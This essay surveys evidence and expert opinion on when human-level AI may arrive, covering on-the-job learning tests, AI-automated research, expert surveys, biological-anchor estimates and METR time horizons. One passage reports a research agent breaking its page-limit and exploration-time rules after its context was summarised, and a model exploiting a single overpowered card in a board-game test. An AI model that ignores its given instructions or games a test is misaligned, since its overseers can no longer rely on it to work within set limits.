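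Amodei's best example was programming. Customers who use Claude to write code seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel answered that programmers have an unusual advantage, because the code is a written record of everything the team has done. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since a model can read in one go what a new engineer would take six months to learn.

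They seem to agree about programming, so the question is how many other jobs leave such a good record. Video editing could leave one if somebody kept each draft with the version Patel approved. A list of his preferences would probably be less useful, because people often can't put their taste into words. The Kalamang experiments also suggest that examples are more useful, since the models learned mostly from them.

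Even a good record may be too long for a model to read at once. Leading models now accept a million tokens, which would take a person about 60 hours to read at 200 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours, or 16 million tokens at the same rate, before counting any pictures or sound. Amodei regards longer inputs as an engineering problem. Chips have to store intermediate results for every token, and developers have to train models on inputs as long as the ones users will supply. If they don't, performance can get worse as the input grows, and Patel had heard people complain about this.

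The closest published test of learning on the job suggests that the amount of text a model can take in is not the main constraint. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play a little-known, card-based board game ten times, which would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours. There are 21 objectives, and only the better of the last two playthroughs counts. Models can keep notes, which they need because the software summarises older material when the input reaches a set length. Epoch AI tried five models with that limit at 250,000 tokens and again at close to the maximum. Four did at least as well with the shorter limit, and one of these, GPT-5.5, did much better. Only Claude Fable 5 clearly benefited from the longer limit.

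Practice didn't help at first either. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models had played up to 30 times without improving. They kept losing too many cards to obstacles and hostile creatures, a basic mistake because the day ends when the player's deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way, and a player who moves at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. The models also tried few starting decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst.

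Newer models do learn from practice. Epoch AI now compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, in one version of the test, the extra playthroughs added five objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's score and two or three to the scores of other leading models. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a list of that researcher's reports. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned it because it let players avoid much of the strategy.

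This is good evidence that notes can replace some lasting learning, and the true gains may be larger. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the test, thought the arrangements for notes and summaries held the models back. It also found that models left contradictions unresolved and filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes. But the gains may stop early. Until September, Epoch AI tried runs of 18 playthroughs and found the extra practice made little difference. Patel's editor keeps improving for about 1,000 hours, and no comparable test of a model is nearly that long.

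Greenblatt roughly estimated to Patel that a leading model can learn as much about a large codebase from an hour of reading as a person does in a few weeks. Its understanding then levels off, well short of that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. He thought the models of early 2025 could match only about a day of human work. These are one researcher's impressions, but they fit the board-game results, in which models learned something and then stopped improving.

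He expects developers to raise that ceiling by training models to learn. They would build a great many tasks in which a model has to work out an unfamiliar situation with limited resources and is penalised for its mistakes. With enough of this practice, a model could start at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, knowing little about its factories, and learn the job from the information in its input.

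Patel doubted it, because the cleverest people he knows aren't very effective in fields they don't understand, and a brilliant new graduate put in charge of nuclear negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that a fast learner with time to prepare and people to consult would do fairly well, because most fields are shallow. In the bookkeeping example, a model would have to get within a factor of about ten of a person. The evidence so far doesn't show whether this kind of training can do that in a complicated workplace.

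### Having AI find the better method

Greenblatt's main argument would hold even if human-level AI does need a better way of learning. He thinks AI systems may soon do AI research as well as the best human experts, and they could then look for that method themselves. This is an objection only to the claim's conclusion about timing, because the ability could still be necessary even if people don't have to discover it.

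He thinks AI research suits current training methods because results are easy to measure. A developer can ask a model to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible, then score the attempt automatically. Someone trying to double the speed of training can also see when they are halfway there, whereas a mathematician may have no idea how close they are to a proof. Separate improvements can usually be combined. A developer could also plant a subtle bug in a training program and reward the model for finding it.

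Patel himself suggested the task most directly relevant to the missing ability. The developer would reward a model for building a game-playing program that improves, by any method, each time it replays the same game. Sample efficiency is measurable, so a model can practise looking for ways to increase it. But a method that works in a small program may fail in a large one. Greenblatt said the hardest results to check are those of very large experiments, which companies can afford to run only a few times. He expects the transfer of skill from small experiments to large ones to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

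Patel's first objection was that AI has produced impressive results in mathematics but nothing like group theory, a whole new way of thinking about a subject. Finding a better way of learning might require an idea like that. Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a shallow field in which the important ideas are simple and most of the difficulty is in the details. He thinks developers could have trained a model as old as GPT-3 to reason, with interesting results, if they had got those details right. Patel asked why the many researchers who wanted to do this in 2022 hadn't managed it. Greenblatt blamed bugs and a shortage of computing power, since more computing power can make up for imperfect methods. That answer partly supports Patel, because automated researchers might also have to wait for more computing power.

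Patel's other objection was that much of the progress since GPT-3 has come from an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that pays specialists to turn their judgement into worked examples and training tasks. He doubted that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 good at programming without such material. An AI system working alone in a data centre would have no similar material for learning politics or factory management.

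Greenblatt thought that developers had gained more from learning which tasks to build, and from having AI build them, than from hiring more experts. He guessed that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5 per cent of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. His comparison shows that something can be important despite a small share of spending, and that developers need some expert data. It doesn't contradict Greenblatt's claim that the last few doublings of that data made little difference.

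Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are testing this by training models with the best current method on data from each year since 2019, and with each year's method on the best current data. People may still dispute the result, because Greenblatt counts better filtering of web pages as research, although it would show up in the experiment as better data.

AI systems depend on expert data partly because their sample efficiency is poor. People learn law from far fewer worked cases than a model does, so a better learning method would reduce the expert data a model needs. Patel's objection would therefore be strongest if AI systems ran short of expert data on AI research before they found such a method. That seems less likely than a shortage of expert data on politics, since AI companies employ many AI research experts and already record much of their work in code.

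### Agents and open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether current systems can do the less measurable part of the work. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference, one about controlling the personality a language model adopts and the other about detecting when a table of data differs in kind from a model's training data. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers.

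They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering. It read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the authors found its first ideas sensible and similar to their own. But it discarded those ideas after small, weak tests. For the personality question, it had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When an AI reviewer repeatedly told it that the paper wasn't good enough, it narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of starting again. It finished with more than half its budget unspent.

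Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. But two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as they point out. The models are no longer the best available, and the research results might be different with newer ones, given how far scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen since Opus 4.8.

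The results are discouraging about current models but compatible with Greenblatt's forecast. He told Patel that current models match mediocre researchers, who aren't much use, and that what they most lack is a feel for which experiments to run. The agents showed much the same weakness. Kirgis and colleagues also note that AI companies may not need open-ended research if they can make enough progress by improving measurable scores. Their AI reviewer raised many of the human graders' criticisms, so developers might be able to use such a reviewer to train models to do better research. But it saw only bad papers, so it may reject good ones too.

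The experiment also weakens the case that notes can replace lasting learning. The agents acknowledged rules about page limits and exploration time early on, then broke them after the software summarised their earlier work. An agent that forgot its instructions within a week would be a poor substitute for Patel's editor.

AI companies report faster progress. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, under human supervision. The index rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and AI judges can be generous. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that human experts rejected outright. But constant generosity wouldn't explain such a steep rise. So the index is some evidence that AI is taking over more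 of the research, but weak evidence about how much of the difficult judgement it has taken over.

### How strong the feedback loop is

If AI improves AI research, the resulting models should be better at improving it again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this effect must be for progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. One obstacle is that good ideas usually get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, as long as enough extra workers share the job and build on each other's results.

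Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many tests. They estimate that when developers find a way to get the same results with 1 per cent less computing power, models made with the original amount score about 0.065 points higher. They also assume that it takes about 1 per cent more research effort to find each such improvement, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, the extra 0.065 points must therefore add at least another 1 per cent to research effort:

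1% / 0.065 ≈ 15% for each point on the index.

Their rough estimate of the real figure is 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising. So the loop probably isn't strong enough to sustain itself yet, though it might be soon. The estimate relies on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, which can be misleading. Patel reminded Amodei of a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20 per cent less productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the study is a good reason to want measurements that don't depend on how productive people feel.

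A weaker feedback loop could still help AI systems find a better learning method sooner, because research can get faster without accelerating for ever. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15 to 20 per cent overall, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier.

A strong loop might still not produce human-level AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI systems could become extremely good at making training cheaper while getting little better at management or politics, particularly if they lacked data on those subjects. Faster research would solve this transfer problem only if it led to ways for AI systems to learn those subjects from less data.

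The loop could also stall. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, and the gains would end there. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Developing a new way of learning could well be one of the tasks where AI helps less.

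Greenblatt thinks AI could have its most important consequences without full transfer. He told Patel that AI systems could transform the world if they were very good at designing chips, factories and robots, even if they were poor at politics. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century able to build steamships and telegraphs but with no idea how to win over Parliament. Such systems would fall short of human-level AI, so even if human-level AI is a long way off, AI's largest effects could come sooner.

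## How have experts judged the gap?

In recent surveys, most AI researchers have doubted that current methods are enough for human-level AI, yet some of the same researchers still expect it within five years. People who agree that machines lack something important often disagree about how long it will take to find it.

### Doubts about the method

Sceptics most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society. For a study of the field's future, AAAI (2025) asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

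The study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and 475 people responded to the survey. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents could choose their topics, and 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, while 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76 per cent figure may therefore describe only the people who chose the questions on AGI.

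The question specified a method but no date. A researcher who expected a new idea in 2027 and AGI in 2029 should have answered "very unlikely", while one who expected scaling to succeed after another 50 years should have answered "likely". It was also unclear what counted as a current approach. OpenAI released o1 during the study, and respondents could have seen training models to reason as either more scaling or a new method. If it was a new method, the progress of reasoning models since then isn't evidence against the majority's view.

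The respondents' ideas about what was missing look weaker today. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, using explicit rules and logic like the programs Dreyfus criticised. Models have since become much better at reasoning, mainly because developers used RL to train neural networks. The programs that models write and run could count as symbolic, but the models learned to write them themselves.

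Britain's AI Security Institute interviewed experts about the same problem in 2025 and described the interviews in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025). In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) list poor adaptability and little capacity for original insight among the limits of AI systems in September 2025. But they observe that much of the progress on these limits had come from more computing power. So a researcher can believe that AI systems lack an ability and still expect scaling to supply some of it.

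A much smaller survey, by the technology news site Cybernews, asked both how AGI would be reached and when. It questioned 103 people who had worked on AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it first trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent in three to five years. Yet 52.4 per cent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

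These percentages correspond to 68 people who thought AGI existed or was at most five years away, and 54 who thought it needed a breakthrough. There were 103 respondents, so at least 19 gave both answers. Unless some of them contradicted themselves, they expected both the breakthrough and AGI within five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6 per cent thought superintelligence, AI far better than the best human experts, would need a breakthrough. The sample is too small to show how common any view is among researchers, but it shows that people can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon.

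### Surveys that ask for a date

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which researchers thought this had a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
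|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and analysed 1,580 responses. It published the results only in September 2026, but the 2042 date does not reflect models released in 2025 and 2026.

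Some respondents instead estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their date was 2098, 56 years later. This is very hard to reconcile with the first answer, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The survey's researchers could not fully explain the difference. People may think of separate tasks when they read one question and of whole occupations, such as nurse or judge, when they read the other. Eight years of progress in AI moved the forecast much less than this change of wording did.

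The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also includes superforecasters, who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

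- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

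The date of 2050 leaves out the possibility that AGI never arrives this century. Including it gives a chance by 2050 of roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 40 per cent.

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent around 2057, if it rises at a steady rate between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

AI Impacts used the stricter standard, since its definition covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Its respondents still gave an earlier date, and they answered more than a year before the panel did. People with the same beliefs would have given a later date for the harder target, so the difference must come from who answered or how they understood the questions. Dates from older surveys were similar. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, republished in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*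 (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), the median respondent expected machines that could do most human professions by 2040 to 2050.

The panel's answers also depend on what its members think other members will say. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, first reported a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but a panellist who expected AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counted, should still have answered 2045.

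### What individual experts think is missing

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Well-known researchers disagree just as much. The table lists what each researcher thinks current systems lack and the most informative date each has given.

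| Expert | What is missing | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, November 2025 | Reliable generalisation | 5 to 20 years, for a system that learns as well as a person |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | Continual learning, reliable use of computers, other mental abilities | About 10 years, for AGI |
| Yann LeCun, October 2024 | An understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, planning | "Several years if not a decade", for human-level AI |
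| Gary Marcus, mid-2026 | Real invention, full range of human abilities | Not this decade, for AGI |
| François Chollet, August 2025 | Efficient adaptation to new problems | About 5 years, for AGI |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Continual learning, better memory, consistent reasoning | 2 to 3 years, for AGI |
| Oriol Vinyals, May 2026 | Learning from experience, real breakthroughs | No date |
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | Perhaps nothing essential | About 50% within 1 to 3 years and 90% within 10, for a "country of geniuses" in a data centre |
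| Ryan Greenblatt, April 2026 | Judgement about which research to pursue | Just under 30% by the end of 2028, for full automation of AI research |

LeCun rejects current methods more firmly than almost anyone, but he expected other methods to reach human-level AI, and his date for it was not especially late. When he gave the date, he said it didn't really conflict with the forecast of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who had written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. In May 2026 LeCun still maintained that language models aren't intelligent, on the grounds that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, 2026).

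According to the same article, Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Hassabis and Karpathy also name continual learning as a gap, but Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and Karpathy in about 2035. Sutskever's range for a system that learns as well as a person extends to 2045. The experts who think something important is missing therefore give dates up to 17 years apart, even though most of them name similar gaps.

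Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, explained his estimate in an interview with Patel. He thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult, and said that on average "it just feels like a decade to me". This is an intuition, and Kahneman and Klein thought reliable intuition needs regularity and timely feedback. Forecasting new ideas offers neither, because each idea is different and the feedback can take decades.

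Karpathy said people generalise better because they are bad at memorising and so have to look for general patterns, whereas models can memorise so much that it distracts them. If he is right, the missing idea might be a way to make models remember less, which is very different from building the world models LeCun wants. In October 2025 Karpathy thought AI agents did not yet work well enough to employ like an intern, but by February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically started to work the previous December.

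Chollet also changed his forecast, shortening it in 2025 from about ten years to about five because reasoning models had begun to show the ability to adapt that his ARC tests measure. In April 2026, Greenblatt roughly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, which had been about 15 per cent. Amodei's date has hardly moved. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years.

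Other forecasts depend more explicitly on the missing ability. Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AGI is not imminent unless models soon learn on the job. The blogger Scott Alexander treats continual learning as one of several things that might go wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. His later dates allow for the possibility that models' notes can't make up for their poor memory.

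### Hassabis's changing forecast

Hassabis moved his forecast more than anyone else in the table during 2026. At Davos in January he said AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people, "and I mean all". Hassabis wanted it to be able to produce a new theory of physics like Einstein's, create a new genre of art, and match the physical skill of elite athletes. He said current systems were nowhere near this.

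In April Hassabis thought there was a very good chance of AGI within five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). That month he also told the start-up investor Y Combinator that continual learning, memory and reasoning still needed work. In a talk at Stanford about two months later, he predicted "2030 plus or minus a year". By October he was telling *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away, and said he was "updating nearer and nearer". The middle of his range moved from about 2033 to 2029 in nine months.

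Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of the AI chief's confidence to progress with agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks. But he hasn't announced that anyone has solved the problems he listed in April, so he may just expect to solve them sooner.

His target may have become easier too. Accounts of the October interview mention human-level cognition but not athletic skill. They also describe a test in which an AI system must repeat one of Einstein's discoveries using only earlier knowledge. The Free Press Journal reports that the system would have to derive general relativity from what physicists knew in 1911, while Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that it would have to reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from knowledge up to 1901. Either version would demand original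 thought, but a system could pass without being able to control a robot.

Marcus agrees with Hassabis's January definition of AGI and says AGI won't arrive this decade. If Hassabis has dropped physical skill from that definition, they now disagree partly about what counts as AGI. They still disagree strongly about invention.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier, and in November it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

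### How accurate have they been?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Both groups also expected slower progress than occurred on three widely used tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading.

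In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

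That example is less dramatic than it sounds. According to a comment on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts were still wrong, but two more problems accounted for most of the rise they had expected to take until 2030.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons may be more revealing. When the 2026 survey began, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling about every seven months, the same as the long-run rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

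The experts also gave a model an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Eight hours is about 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, so at one doubling every seven months, a model would reach it in autumn 2027. The experts either expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or did not compare their two answers. Superforecasters gave 2028, which fits the trend better.

Individual doubters have made similar mistakes. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Language models were getting this example right within about a year. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Their examples were meant to show limits that turned out not to exist, but both could reply that their deeper objections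 survive, since a model that describes a moving table may not be able to control a robot, and later models still make things up.

Optimists have been wrong mainly about when AI would replace whole kinds of work. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. In April 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years at most. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which was not true of the industry as a whole by that September. He was more accurate in 2023, when he told Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a well-educated person over an hour of conversation.

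This record is a good reason to expect AI to pass a given test sooner than the median expert predicts. It's a weaker reason to expect human-level AI sooner, because AI has often done better on tests than at useful work. The experts' dates for human-level AI would be too late if the missing abilities improve as quickly as the tested ones. But if those abilities require an unrelated idea, past errors about test scores are little guide to when they will arrive.

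### Who answers, and what they have to gain

Academic surveys probably miss many of the people who build the leading models. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six venues, and Portfolio reports that frontier companies have been publishing less at such venues. Only about 10 per cent responded. The organisers checked the 2023 survey for bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but that check doesn't cover people who were never invited.

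Researchers at AI companies have seen unpublished results, which should improve their forecasts. But they also chose to work on a technology that they presumably expected to succeed, and many own shares that would rise in value if it did. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those of the heads of AI companies. The difference could reflect better information inside the companies, a stronger wish to believe in the technology, or both.

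Predictions of short timelines help companies raise money and recruit, and can also serve a political purpose. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to language models, and Sutskever's is looking for a better way of learning. Investors in either company have more to gain if current methods fall short. Marcus has argued publicly for years that they will.

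None of this makes a forecast wrong, but a statement that goes against its author's interest deserves extra weight. Vinyals helps lead Gemini and still says it can't learn from experience. Chollet built his reputation on tests that machines failed, and moved his forecast earlier when machines began to pass them.

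## What difference does the gap make to a forecast?

Experts usually estimate when human-level AI will arrive by making a single overall judgement. Forecasters have also built explicit models, which extend a measurable trend, such as growth in computing power or in the length of task an AI system can complete, to a threshold. Each model includes an assumption about how well AI systems generalise, though its builders may call it something else. Changing that assumption can move the date by a few months or by decades.

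### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates on several comparisons with biology, or "anchors". The ones she gave most weight used the brain as a guide to how large the model must be, then asked how much experience a neural network of that size would need:

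training computation = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. D is the number of samples it learns from, which grows with the size of the model. H, the effective horizon, is the length of each sample in seconds, or more exactly, how much experience it takes on average to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, so H is about a second. If a model ran three-month projects and learned only from how each one turned out, H would be around 500 working hours, or 1.8 million seconds. The table uses Cotra's central figure of 10^16 for F and a round number, 10^15, for D.

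| Effective horizon | Operations needed | Compared with pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro (about 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10^31 | a million times as many |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 10^34 | a billion times |
| 1 million seconds (12 days) | 10^37 | a trillion times |

The right row depends on how well the model generalises. The top row is about right if skill learned by predicting one word at a time carries over to projects that last for months, while the bottom row is closer if a model can master long projects only by completing a great many of them. Cotra also considered the ability to learn new skills quickly. If developers have to train it directly, each sample may need to contain a whole episode of learning, which could last hours or weeks. A good value function of the kind Sutskever describes would shorten H, because the model would get useful feedback before the task ends.

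A factor of a thousand need not mean a long delay. If computing power for leading models keeps growing about fivefold a year, a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years. If better methods also cut the computation needed by two-thirds every year, the same gain takes about 2.5 years. But spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If developers could rely only on cheaper chips, and prices halved every two and a half years, the same gain would take 25 years.

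Cotra gave a 20 per cent weight to horizons between a second and 17 minutes, 30 per cent to those from there to 12 days, and 15 per cent to longer ones. She gave most of the rest to other anchors, such as the computation done by evolution, and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that no anchor was right. Her median date was about 2052. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think developers might not need to train models specifically to learn quickly, which made short horizons more plausible. Compute-based forecasts now generally have central estimates in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues.

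The formula assumes a single horizon for all training, but developers now do most training on short samples and then add a smaller number of long tasks. If the early training transfers well, the model needs relatively few long tasks, and the total is far below the bottom row. The formula also has no separate term for a missing idea. Someone who thinks no amount of present-day training would produce human-like learning can only express that belief through Cotra's last 10 per cent, and the other 90 per cent doesn't help with their forecast.

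### METR's time horizons

METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans, and extends the trend. This method avoids comparisons with the brain. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it argued that AI agents struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step.

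To build the measure, METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model on the tasks six times, then fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, T is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the chance is exactly one half. METR's average fit corresponds to a k of about 0.87, which means that the odds of failure rise by about 80 per cent each time the task doubles in length.

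The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. For 80 per cent success, t has to be about a fifth of T. For 99 per cent, it has to be about a two-hundredth, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks of up to about five minutes. METR hasn't measured 99 per cent horizons, because that would take many more very short tasks. Still, the calculation supports Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent is a low bar. The choice of success rate matters less for the trend, since METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates.

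According to METR figures cited in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. These rates seem fairly robust. METR (2026) recalculated 14 models' horizons with a larger set of tasks and mostly got results within the original margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at one doubling every four months, that would shift a forecast by only about five months.

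The difference between the two doubling times matters much more. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. That would take a little over two years if each doubling takes four months, and about four years if each takes seven.

METR has had trouble measuring recent models with its task suite. Cotra guessed in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had few tasks that were hard enough for the model. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that this made it hard to tell whether progress had really sped up.

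METR extended the suite in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially on the longer tasks, but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

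### Does the trend hold outside software?

Anyone who uses METR's trend to forecast human-level AI assumes that progress on software tasks is some guide to progress on other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tested this assumption by estimating horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from records of Tesla's driving software.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
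|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
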